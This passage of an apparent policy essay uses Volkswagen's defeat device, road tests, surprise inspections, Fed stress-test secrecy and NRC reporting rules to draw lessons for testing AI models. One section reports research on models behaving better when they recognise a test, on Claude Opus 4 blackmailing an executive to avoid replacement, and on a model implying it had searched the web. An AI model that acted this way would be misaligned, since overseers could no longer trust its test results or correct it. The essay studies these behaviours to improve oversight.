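| A, a rented Volkswagen | 15 to 35 times | About half the standard |
| B, a privately owned Volkswagen | 5 to 20 times | Less than half the standard |
| C, rented | At or below it, but about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The team had good reason to trust these numbers. It had compared the portable equipment with laboratory instruments, and it started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. Car C also showed that a diesel could meet the standard in most ordinary driving. But Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing wider conclusions from only three cars, and they did not accuse anyone of cheating.

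American regulators were already testing used cars at the time, but they ran them on rollers using the standard driving schedules, and Volkswagen's software would have recognised those tests too. Testing customers' cars therefore helps only if the tester also drives them as customers would.

The university's findings led the EPA and the California Air Resources Board to investigate. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. In December 2014 it began a recall that was supposed to fix the problems, but California tested the repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after the agencies made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. The agencies announced the violations on 18 September in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen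 of Clean Air Act Violations*.

The agencies got Volkswagen's admission by withholding approval for its next product, without first having to find the hidden code. A regulator that could only ask questions would have been in a much weaker position, because each of the company's explanations took months to disprove.

### Penalties and trials up to 2026

Volkswagen soon admitted that 11 million of its diesels worldwide had the software, Scientific American reported. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies in the US and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Knauth (2026), in *Neuer Anlauf für Betrugsprozess*, puts its total US penalties and compensation at more than $20 billion. That is about $34,000 for each car it sold there with the software. By July 2026 the worldwide total had passed €32 billion, according to Gulf News' *Major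 carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*.

Cases against individuals have gone much more slowly. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers of fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, who led diesel development, received four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden two years and seven months. The other two got suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months (Euronews (2025)). The verdicts are under appeal. The court has provisionally halted the case against Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, because he is unfit for trial. He denies criminal responsibility.

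A fifth fraud trial opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Letzter größerer Betrugsprozess beginnt* announced seven defendants and more than 150 court dates, running to December 2028. Only six defendants remained when the trial opened, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). The court could still be hearing evidence 13 years after Volkswagen confessed.

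Other carmakers have done better in court. In July 2026 the High Court in London examined 20 sample cars made by Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, and rejected most of the claims that they contained defeat devices. It found against the carmakers on a few features, including a coolant device in Mercedes cars. The judge said it wasn't enough for drivers to show that emission controls worked less well outside test conditions.

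The ruling depended on what the law counts as a defeat device. American law covers any feature that weakens emission controls in conditions a driver can reasonably expect, with exceptions for purposes such as starting the engine or protecting it from damage. European law is similar. If a car's emission controls weaken in cold weather, the manufacturer might therefore be cheating or protecting the engine, and the extra pollution doesn't show which.

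### Unannounced tests and road tests

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) wrote to tell carmakers that, in addition to the standard tests, it might test any vehicle using driving schedules and conditions that people could reasonably expect in normal use. Autocar's *EPA introduces real-world tests* noted that carmakers should expect their test cars back with more miles on them than usual.

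The letter relied on a power that the EPA already had. After the letter, carmakers could no longer know every test schedule in advance, so software that stored the official ones would fail to recognise some tests. The software could still detect a test from other signs, such as a steering wheel that never moves, which is a reason to test on roads as well as rollers.

The European Union made road tests a condition of approval. It had been working on them before the scandal, and carmakers sat on the working group. Under rules that took effect for new models in September 2017, a tester fits portable equipment to the car and drives for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, split about equally among town, country and motorway. The route isn't fixed, but temperature, altitude and driving style must stay within set ranges.

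European lawmakers let cars exceed the laboratory limit on the road, which for diesels is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. They did this partly because portable equipment is less precise and partly because carmakers wanted time to redesign their engines.

| New models from | Allowed multiple of the limit | Allowed on the road (milligrams per kilometre) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
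| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

The first margin was generous, and several cities challenged it in court. But most diesels were emitting far more than even 2.1 times the limit. If regulators had insisted on the full limit from the start, they might have waited years longer for any road test.

Europe also began checking cars after sale. Since September 2020, each member state has had to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, and at least a fifth of these tests must cover emissions. A country with 2.8 million registrations, roughly as many as Germany, must therefore run at least 70 tests, including at least 14 for emissions. The European Commission can also test cars itself. It can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle, and because so few cars are tested, deterrence depends heavily on the size of the fine.

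### Cleaner diesels and inflated baselines

Other carmakers' diesel cars also exceeded emissions limits on the road, though Volkswagen was unusual in how it hid the problem. ICCT (2014) collected data from 97 trips by 15 new diesel cars, which emitted about seven times the European limit on average. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to University of Michigan LSA, about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. Many carmakers didn't deny that their emissions controls weakened on the road, but argued that exceptions in the law allowed this.

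A wider study, ICCT (2017), found a smaller excess, with diesel cars and vans in 11 large markets emitting 2.3 times their limits on average. That average includes older vehicles, whose looser limits were easier to meet.

Diesels became much cleaner once they had to pass a road test. In 2019 the German motoring club ADAC reported that, in its own tests, diesels approved under the new rules emitted about three-quarters less nitrogen oxide than models approved under the previous version of the standard. The laboratory limit had stayed at 80 milligrams, so a tighter limit can't explain the drop. The road test didn't reduce emissions from cars that people already owned, many of which are still in use.

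Carmakers also found that they could benefit from overstating carbon dioxide emissions. From 2017 Europe replaced its laboratory test for fuel use with a more realistic one, and it planned to set the limits for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from a starting level in 2021. A higher starting level would make every later limit easier to meet. If cars really emitted 100 grams per kilometre, a 15 percent cut would bring the limit to 85. If carmakers declared 104.5 grams instead, the limit would be 88.8, almost 4 grams higher, with no change to the cars.

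In 2018 the European Commission found that carmakers were declaring emissions 4.5 percent higher on average than they had measured, and up to 13 percent higher in some cases. There were also signs that some had raised the measurements themselves, for example by switching off the fuel-saving stop-start function during tests. The old rules allowed carmakers to declare more than they measured because nobody had previously seen a reason to exaggerate pollution. Lawmakers responded by basing the starting level on measured values.

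A road test wouldn't have caught this overstatement, since the cars emitted less than their makers declared. An AI regulator that set next year's limit as a share of this year's figure would give developers a similar reason to test with weak safeguards, because a higher figure this year would raise next year's limit.

Europe now also collects fuel readings from meters inside new cars. In 2024 the Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars used about 20 percent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, while plug-in hybrids used about three and a half times as much. Much of the hybrid gap arose because owners charged their cars less often than the official calculation assumed, so the official figure could be badly wrong without anyone cheating.

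### AI models that recognise tests

An AI developer could copy Volkswagen deliberately, for example by applying stricter filters to accounts it knows belong to a regulator. That would be a defeat device in the ordinary sense, and investigators could look for the code or the people who ordered it. A developer could also tune a model on questions close to those in the test. This can happen without bad faith, as the training of a few Claude models on blackmail scenarios shows.

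A model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Language models learn from text that includes papers about AI testing, and many tests have an artificial feel that people notice too. Volkswagen's engineers had to store a curve for each official test schedule, whereas a model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use as a side effect of getting better at understanding its situation.

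Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to come from a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a regulator only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This suggests that recognising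 a test changes behaviour but doesn't prove it, because something else about a run could have affected both the model's judgement of whether the situation was real and its choice to blackmail.

A joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in September 2025 came closer to showing that believing it is being tested causes a model to behave better. Training against secretive behaviour lowered the rate at which OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied how strongly the model believed this, it behaved better when the belief was stronger. Some of the drop may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, and the researchers couldn't determine how much.

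Developers now report when their models appear to recognise tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) stated that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Apollo Research found that early versions of the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo did not think its usual tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without a lot more work.

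Newer, more capable models are probably better than these at spotting tests. Counting remarks about being tested also gives only a minimum, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

A gap between how an AI system behaves in tests and in use is therefore weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the gap at Volkswagen, where somebody had to write the settings that caused it. But it makes the reported safety figure just as unreliable so, as with the NRC's grey mark, a regulator shouldn't have to prove intent before warning the public about the figure.

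### Buying access like a customer

In-use testing means testing a product after approval, as customers have it and under ordinary conditions. The simplest form for AI is to open ordinary accounts, without telling the developer, and send the model the kinds of requests used in the official test. The West Virginia University team put the same cars through both laboratory and road tests, so differences between individual cars couldn't explain the gap between the results. A regulator should likewise use comparable requests and the same scoring in both tests, and change only who appears to be asking and how.

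The number of requests needed depends on the size of the gap the regulator wants to detect. Suppose the developer's official figure is 2 percent dangerous answers and the true rate for customers is 6 percent. About 370 requests in each test would give an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant difference. If the true rate were 4 percent, each test would need about 1,140. Marking 1,140 answers at two minutes each would take a specialist 38 hours, so marking would probably cost far more than access.

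An account that sends hundreds of questions about biological weapons will also attract attention, and the developer may rightly block it. The regulator can spread its requests over many accounts and count each block as part of the result, because a real attacker would face the same blocks. The testers would need legal protection, since they would be breaking most developers' terms of use.

Anonymous accounts hide the tester from the company, but the model may still detect the test if the requests read like test questions. Testers using ordinary accounts also can't reach versions that a developer supplies only to selected customers, and they can't measure how often real users make dangerous requests.

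### Sampling real conversations

A model can't mistake a real conversation for a test. Testing with real conversations raises privacy concerns, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages, but a regulator can get a useful figure without reading these conversations. The developer can run an agreed scoring program on a random sample inside its own systems, strip out names and other identifying details, and pass on only the counts. A few cleared reviewers could then read a small number of the flagged conversations to check the scoring.

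In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool with some of these features. A model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, and analysts see only groups large enough to hide any one person. Anthropic used Clio on a million conversations.

Developers can also test a model on real conversations before launch. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had removed identifying details from past conversations and had a new model write fresh answers to them. The new model was much less likely to treat these conversations as tests than it was with the usual artificial scenarios. The method also revealed a kind of deception that nobody had designed a test for, in which the model used a web tool as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched. But the model can't take real actions in a replayed conversation, so the method suits chat better than long tasks in which a model changes files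 or spends money.

The main weakness is that the developer controls the sample and could leave out a group of customers. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. The developer also has no conversations to sample from models that people download and run themselves. A careful attacker may split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions across several accounts, and a program that scores one conversation at a time would pass every one.

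### Repeating tests after updates

Developers can change a model's instructions and filters overnight, whereas carmakers couldn't easily change cars they had already sold. So a regulator should repeat its test after each announced update, and at random times in between to catch unannounced ones. At the same time, it can check that the service still runs the model it tested.

How often the regulator tests matters more than how large each test is. If a faulty update stays in place for a week and the regulator tests on one random day a month, it will miss the fault about three times in four. A small weekly test would run while the update was in place, although the regulator might need several weeks of results to detect a modest change. The regulator also has to keep replacing its questions, because each one reaches the developer's computers and could be used in training.

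All of these methods begin when customers get the model, which is too late for the risks from models that a developer is still using only internally. At that stage there are no accounts to buy or customer conversations to sample. Cars can be tested after they are sold because they pollute little before then.

An evaluator embedded in the company would have to apply the same method to its own staff's use of the model. The evaluator could sample the tasks that employees give the model and compare its behaviour on them with its behaviour in the official test. Those records contain fewer private conversations but more trade secrets, so developers will have different reasons to resist. California receives confidential summaries of internal risks, but these can't replace an embedded evaluator's checks because they come from the company and outsiders can't pay to use the model to verify them.

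## Changing or withholding the indicators

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA kept its pollution limits public but stopped telling carmakers every driving schedule it might use. An AI regulator can do the same with its test questions or withhold much more. "Secret testing" can mean any of three measures, which differ in how much a company knows beforehand.

| Measure | What the company knows | What it doesn't know |
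|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | What the regulator measures, how it scores answers and where the threshold is | The particular questions |
| Random draw | The full list of indicators and their thresholds | Which indicators the regulator will use this time |
| Hidden indicators | That the regulator will judge the product's safety | What the regulator measures |

### When unpredictability spreads effort

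Suppose a regulator publishes ten indicators, each the rate of dangerous answers in one area, such as biology or hacking. A developer can prepare its model for only two of them. The model then gives dangerous answers 2 percent of the time in those two areas and 6 percent of the time in the other eight. If the regulator always uses the same two indicators, the developer prepares for those and scores 2 percent.

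If the regulator instead draws two of the ten areas at random after the developer has finished preparing, there are 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 possible pairs. Only one of those pairs consists of the two that the developer prepared.

| Areas drawn | Chance | Average rate of dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both prepared | 1 in 45 | 2% |
| One prepared | 16 in 45 | 4% |
| Neither prepared | 28 in 45 | 6% |

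Over many draws the result averages 5.2 percent, the true average of all ten areas. The draw therefore removes the bias, though any single result is less precise.

A more accurate figure makes the model safer only if the developer responds by preparing for more areas. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams to speed traps. Drivers who know which roads the police are watching slow down on those roads. Drivers who don't know will slow down everywhere if they fear the fine enough, and otherwise nowhere. For a developer, preparing for an indicator pays if

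chance that the regulator draws it × penalty for a bad result > cost of preparing

Suppose preparing for each area costs $3 million and the penalty for a bad result is $10 million. If the regulator secretly draws two of ten areas to test, the expected penalty is $2 million per area, so the developer saves money by preparing for none of them. If the regulator had announced the two areas, the developer would have prepared for both. With a $20 million penalty, the expected penalty rises to $4 million per area and the developer prepares for all ten. Secrecy starts to help when the penalty reaches $15 million, and below that it weakens the incentive to prepare.

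Lazear concludes that a regulator should concentrate incentives on those who find it hard to comply, which for weak students means announcing exactly what the test requires. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) reaches a related conclusion about policing, that occasional bursts of intense surveillance can be part of the strategy that minimises crime.

Hiding the entire list weakens the incentive further. If the developer thinks the regulator might be using any 2 of 100 possible indicators, preparing for any one of them would be worth the cost only if the penalty exceeded $150 million.

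Unpredictability can also discourage gaming by making people fear a bad draw. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyse a worker with two tasks who knows which one is easier, while the employer doesn't. If the employer publishes a single pay formula, the worker neglects the harder task. The paper's remedy is to publish two formulas, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random. The worker then has a reason to work on both tasks, for fear that the chosen formula will favour the neglected one.

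For example, a developer might divide 100 units of effort between biology and hacking. One formula weights biology at 80 percent and hacking at 20 percent, and the other reverses the weights. If the developer puts everything into biology, it scores 80 or 20, depending on which formula is drawn. If it splits its effort equally, it scores 50 either way. Both strategies average 50, so only a developer that dislikes risk has a reason to split.

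Ederer and colleagues prove that a published formula is better than a random choice if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, isn't risk-averse enough, or works for an employer who cares little about balance between the tasks. With a random choice, the employer also has to pay more, because the worker bears more risk. The random choice works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task and the employer can measure performance accurately.

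Many AI developers will know far better than their regulator which safeguards are easy to improve, which favours a random draw. It is less clear whether they dislike risk enough for the draw to work. A hospital manager could lose a job over one bad rating, whereas a rich company might treat an occasional fine as a business expense, though a delayed launch would probably worry it more. The worker in the model knows both formulas in advance, so the argument supports drawing from a published list but doesn't directly support hiding the list.

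### Surprise inspections of restaurants and hospitals

American local governments kept the air cleaner on days when they knew the pollution monitors would be running. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) reports that restaurants in Las Vegas behave similarly when they know an inspector is nearby. Health inspectors there don't announce routine visits, but in a casino or shopping mall they often inspect several restaurants in a row, so those after the first have time to hear that an inspector is in the building.

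Makofske compared each restaurant's results when inspectors visited it first with its results when they visited it later, using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants between 2014 and 2020. Restaurants visited first received 21 percent more demerits and 31 percent more citations for critical violations, which are those most directly linked to food poisoning. Most of the difference came from faults that staff can fix quickly, which suggests that the restaurants visited later used their warning to clean up.

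The difference was between about 5.7 and 6.9 demerits. Both scores normally earn an A, because a B starts at 11. But each critical violation adds 5 demerits, so a restaurant near the threshold could keep its A by fixing one such violation in time.

Under graded oversight, a regulator inspects businesses with bad results more often. Makofske points out that such a regulator may target the businesses that are worst at predicting inspections and miss worse offenders that anticipate them.

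Surprise inspections made no clear difference to results in Danish hospitals. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in which 23 public hospitals all expected an inspection on a given date. Inspectors kept to the date at 11 hospitals and arrived about three months early at the other 12. The surprised hospitals fully met the standards only 0.6 percentage points less often, well within the margin of error. However, the organisers had agreed to keep the results private and not to let them affect any hospital's accreditation, so managers had little reason to prepare. Las Vegas restaurants, by contrast, have to display their grades to customers.

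People soon find out when unannounced inspectors arrive. In the US, 7.03 percent of patients admitted to hospital during weeks with unannounced inspections died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in other weeks, Healthcare Dive reported. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found the largest drop in major teaching hospitals, from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. The inspectors probably saw better care than patients usually get.

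If a surprise test of an AI model lasts for days, the developer may recognise the first requests and tighten its filters before the rest arrive. For the same problem in restaurant inspections, Makofske suggests sending a team to inspect several restaurants at once. An AI regulator could likewise send all its requests within an hour or two.

### The Federal Reserve's secret models

Bank stress tests are the best-known case of a regulator attaching legal consequences to a calculation that it kept partly secret. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, regularly estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. It uses the results to decide how much capital, broadly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, each bank must have. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the rule, which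 amounts to

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the simulated recession + one year's planned dividends

with everything measured as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank that starts at 13 percent, falls to 10 percent and plans dividends worth 0.5 percent needs a buffer of 3.5 percent on top of its minimum capital.

The Fed told banks about the imaginary recession by 15 February each year, but it didn't publish the full models it used to estimate their losses. It gave only a broad description of the models until 2018 and began to release some equations and worked examples in 2019, according to a post on a Duke University website, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). Banks knew what the Fed was measuring but couldn't calculate their own results. The Fed therefore kept more secret than an examiner who withholds only the questions, but less than it would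 have by hiding the indicator.

Leitner and Williams (2023), in a journal article also called *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, weigh the two risks. A bank can game public models, for example by buying assets whose losses the models underestimate, but if the models are secret it may avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing the test. The regulator can correct for this excessive caution by making the test easier. Even so, Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can be best, for instance when banks are very willing to take risks or when a shortage of capital would do little damage.

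An AI developer could become too cautious in the same way. If it didn't know whether a hidden test counted ordinary questions about infections as dangerous, it might train its model to refuse them, which would make the model less useful to doctors and students.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the test is any good. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec argues that little is known about how accurate the models are because outsiders can't verify them. He uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources at great cost.

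The Fed has now given up most of this secrecy. In December 2024 it announced that it would ask for public comment on its models, and banking groups sued it that month for more openness. When it announced the detailed proposals, the Federal Reserve (2025) said it had made the commitment to seek comment in order to avoid litigation. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, objected to capital requirements "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that reflected the comments.

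The Fed's board approved the final stress test rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will invite comments every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests, according to the same article. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, would prefer the Fed to stop using the tests to set capital requirements and use them instead as a flexible way to find weak points.

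Barr may be right, but there are no results under the new rules yet. Secrecy didn't make the old test hard to pass, since all the large banks passed again in 2026. The clearest lesson for an AI regulator is that companies facing costly requirements will go to court over a formula they can't see, and the regulator may have to publish it at a time it didn't choose.

### Hidden questions in AI tests

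AI researchers already use held-out tests, whose questions the tested company doesn't get to see. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, runs one called AILuminate, which measures how a chat model responds to requests in 12 published hazard categories. For each language, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then divided them into the public and private sets. MLCommons also publishes guidelines on which answers count as violations.

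Publishing a random half of the prompts gives developers fair practice and lets the regulator detect memorisation, because an honestly trained model should do about equally well on both halves. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 2 percent of 500 public prompts and 6 percent of 500 hidden ones. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 500, so the developer most likely trained the model on the public prompts or something very close to them.

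A small gap between the public and hidden scores is less informative than a large one, because the hidden prompts come from the same suppliers and cover the same categories. Training on the style of the public prompts could therefore improve both scores without making the model safer in other situations, as in Anthropic's blackmail experiments. To detect this, a regulator needs some hidden prompts from other writers and in other formats, such as long tasks with software tools.

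Developers can record hidden prompts during an official test, and the rules for practising may let them see some earlier. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses a random subset of about half of the full prompt set and the same private scoring system as the official test. A developer could use it to collect many hidden prompts before its official test, unless the subset is just the public half of the prompt set.

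Even a large set of hidden prompts becomes less reliable as a regulator reuses it. If a regulator with 12,000 prompts picks 500 at random for each test, a developer will have seen about 35 percent of them after ten tests. If the developer trains its model to refuse every prompt it has seen, a true failure rate of 6 percent will show up as about 3.9 percent in the next test. Using each prompt only once avoids this, but the prompts then run out after 24 tests, which is less than half a year of weekly testing.

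The regulator should also limit the number of official attempts and publish every score, so that a developer can't submit many versions of a model and report only the luckiest score, as companies could in Chatbot Arena.

AILuminate uses AI models to judge answers, and its official judge is private. This stops developers from training their models to score well with that judge, but it also makes the judge's mistakes harder for them to find. OpenAI's engineers could examine the standard ARC-AGI-3 software, which is how they discovered that it was deleting their model's reasoning. A similar fault in a hidden safety test could make every model look harmless for years, because developers would have no reason to complain and nobody else could check the test.

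### Comparing results and giving fair notice

New questions make it harder to tell whether a model has improved. If last year's model gave 4 percent dangerous answers to the old questions and this year's gives 5 percent to the new ones, this year's model looks worse. But if the regulator kept last year's model and it gives 7 percent dangerous answers to the new questions, then the new questions are harder and this year's model is safer. This comparison requires one extra test a year.

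A random draw of indicators creates a bigger problem, because the developer that prepared for two areas could score 4 percent one year and 6 percent the next without changing anything. If the regulator acted whenever the average exceeded 5 percent, this developer would escape action 17 times in 45, while one with a rate of 5.2 percent in every area would never escape it. Judging each drawn indicator against its own 5 percent threshold cuts the first developer's chance of escaping to 1 in 45. The Fed's solution, averaging two years of results, also reduces the effect of luck, but it delays the response to a model that has suddenly become more dangerous.

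A regulator can easily give fair notice if it hides only the questions. The developer still knows which behaviour it must prevent and how much of it the rules allow, and it never had a right to rehearse the exact requests. A random draw also gives fair notice if the developer has had time to work on the whole list. Hiding the indicators does not, because the developer could fail a requirement it had no way of knowing about.

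A regulator that keeps questions secret must still answer to the public for their quality. It can publish most of them after use and show only cleared specialists the ones that could help someone build a weapon. Before the test, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question set. When it later releases the questions, anyone can confirm that it didn't swap in harder ones for a developer it disliked. For a random draw, it could use the numbers from a public lottery.

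### The best choice when a result has consequences

For an indicator that triggers regulatory action, the best of the three measures is to publish the indicator, its threshold and its scoring rules, and keep only the questions secret. This prevents most memorisation, gives the developer fair notice and lets outsiders criticise the standard. The regulator has to pay for a steady supply of new questions, but specialists can write them for far less than a single weak test could cost.

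When testing every area thoroughly would be too expensive, the regulator could run a short test in all ten areas and a long one in two drawn at random. The fine for a bad result has to be larger than what the developer saves by neglecting some areas. If the law allows only small fines, the regulator will do more good by announcing in advance that the long tests will cover the two most dangerous areas.

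Hidden indicators are better suited to research, much as Appel thinks the Fed should use its stress tests. A regulator can test measurements that developers don't know about, look for harms that the published list leaves out, and open an ordinary inspection if it finds something worrying. If a measurement proves reliable, the regulator can add it to the published list and penalise bad results only after developers have had time to prepare.

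## Enforcing accurate reporting in nuclear power after Davis-Besse

Penalising bad results gives companies a reason to hide them, so a regulator also needs rules against false reports. The NRC has had such rules for decades, and their best-known test came at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In 2001 its operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, assured the NRC that its inspections had found no sign of leaks through the top of the reactor vessel. A few months later, workers found a hole there the size of a pineapple.

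### The duty to be accurate

The first rule is 10 CFR 50.9, *Completeness and accuracy of information*. As of October 2025, it requires anything that a licensee gives the NRC, or has to keep on file, to be complete and accurate "in all material respects". It makes no exception for voluntary submissions, so it covers the quarterly indicators. It also doesn't mention intent, so an honest mistake can break the rule.

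A licensee must also tell the NRC within two working days when it identifies information with a significant implication for public health and safety. But it breaks this part of the rule only if it recognises the significance itself and fails to report the information. A company that never checks whether a document matters for safety is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that finds it does and doesn't report it.

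The second rule, 10 CFR 50.5, applies to people as well as companies. According to eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct*, employees, contractors and suppliers may not deliberately submit information to the NRC or a licensee that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in some respect material to the NRC. The NRC can therefore act against an engineer who misled only an employer. It introduced the rule in 1991 to warn people without a licence that it could penalise them too.

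The wording of both rules could change. Power Magazine reported that the NRC proposed in 2026 to modernise the part of the regulations that contains them.

### What counts as material, and what it costs

An error is material, roughly, if it could have affected what the NRC did. Under its enforcement policy, the agency similarly grades false information by how it would have responded to the truth. It also considers whether the violation was wilful, which includes careless disregard for accuracy as well as deliberate falsification.

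The table gives the main grades in the policy text that NRC Chairman Wright approved in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*. Level I is the most serious. The NRC (2026) put the revised policy into force on 27 February.

| What the NRC would probably have done with correct information | Wilful | Not wilful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the licensee to stop operating, or taken other immediate action | Level I | Level II |
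| Reconsidered its position, or made substantial further inquiries | Level II | Level III |

Errors in reported indicators have their own severity levels. An error that hides a yellow or red result is a level III violation, and one that makes a white indicator look green is level IV. Leaving out the fourth shutdown in the earlier example would be level IV, and the NRC would normally record it without a fine if the licensee dealt with it properly and hadn't acted wilfully. A wilful violation typically counts as level III or worse.

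For levels I to III, the NRC usually works out the fine like this:

fine = base amount × share for the level × 0, 1 or 2

For a power reactor, the base amount is the legal maximum for one violation on one day, rounded down to the nearest $10,000. The NRC kept that maximum at $372,240 in 2026, which makes the base amount $370,000. The penalty starts at 100 percent of the base amount for a level I violation, 80 percent for level II and 50 percent for level III. The final penalty depends mainly on whether the licensee found the problem itself and how quickly and thoroughly it corrected it.

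The fine for a single violation cannot exceed the daily maximum of $372,240, which removes most of the difference between the levels in the worst cases. Doubling the fine for a level III violation brings it to $370,000. Doubling the fine for a level I or level II violation would bring it well over the cap, so the fine for either is $372,240. A licensee that lied to avoid a shutdown order could therefore pay only $2,240 more than one that made a serious but honest mistake and then handled it badly.

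The NRC can exceed the cap by fining a licensee for each day that a violation continues, if the licensee knew about it and had a clear chance to correct it. It can also suspend or revoke a licence. The NRC cites a federal law that allows revocation for a "material false statement", a label that the policy reserves for egregious cases.

Under the policy, the NRC generally takes no action if a licensee promptly finds and corrects an error before the NRC has relied on the information or asked about it. After that point, the licensee can normally expect some penalty even if it corrects the error. Licensees therefore have a good reason to correct errors quickly.

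### A leak that staff explained away

The cooling water in reactors like Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Control rods enter the reactor vessel through metal tubes, called nozzles, in its lid. If a nozzle cracks, water seeps out and leaves behind boric acid, which can corrode the steel lid.

FirstEnergy had trouble inspecting that lid for years. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) cites a 1996 internal report in which plant staff wrote that they could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the lid through the small openings available. The company had planned in 1994 to add openings that would give access to the whole lid, but it kept postponing the work.

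During a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, workers cleaned boric acid from part of the lid and left the rest. But according to one plant record, they had removed the deposits and a later inspection had found no damage. The engineer responsible for the system signed the work log, which described the job as done "without deviation". The reactor went back into service on 18 May.

Over the next year and a half, several signs suggested a leak. Boric acid fouled the air coolers inside the containment building so quickly that by December 2000 staff were cleaning them about every eight weeks. In 2001 they had to change the filters on radiation monitors more and more often, because boric acid and rust were clogging them. Measured leakage from the cooling system was rising too.

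In *Reply to a Notice of Violation*, Leidich (2005), FirstEnergy's chief nuclear officer, told the NRC that staff had noticed all of this but hadn't connected it. Leidich wrote that the plant had a history of leaks from the flanges above the lid, which are much less dangerous, and that staff assumed the acid came from there. This plausibly explains why staff misjudged the leak, but not why the records described a partly cleaned lid as clean.

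### The answers that won a delay

Other plants had meanwhile found cracked nozzles. In August 2001 the NRC sent operators of this type of reactor a bulletin asking how they had inspected their nozzles, what they had found and what had limited their view. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect again by the end of the year. FirstEnergy preferred to wait for a shutdown already scheduled for early 2002. According to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006), the company sent five letters arguing that its past inspections made it safe to wait.

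The NRC's notice compares two of these letters with the company's own files.

| What FirstEnergy wrote in autumn 2001 | What its records showed |
|---|---|
| The narrow gap above the lid did not get in the way of a proper visual inspection | Internal reports from 1994 and 1996 described inspection at the top of the lid as limited |
| Nothing, when asked what had limited access to the bare metal | Large deposits of boric acid had blocked access in 1998 and 2000 |
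| The 2000 inspection found "some accumulation" of boric acid | Photographs and video from that shutdown showed heavy deposits and evidence of corrosion |
| Staff had seen no visible evidence of leaking nozzles | The deposits were so thick that staff could not inspect every nozzle |
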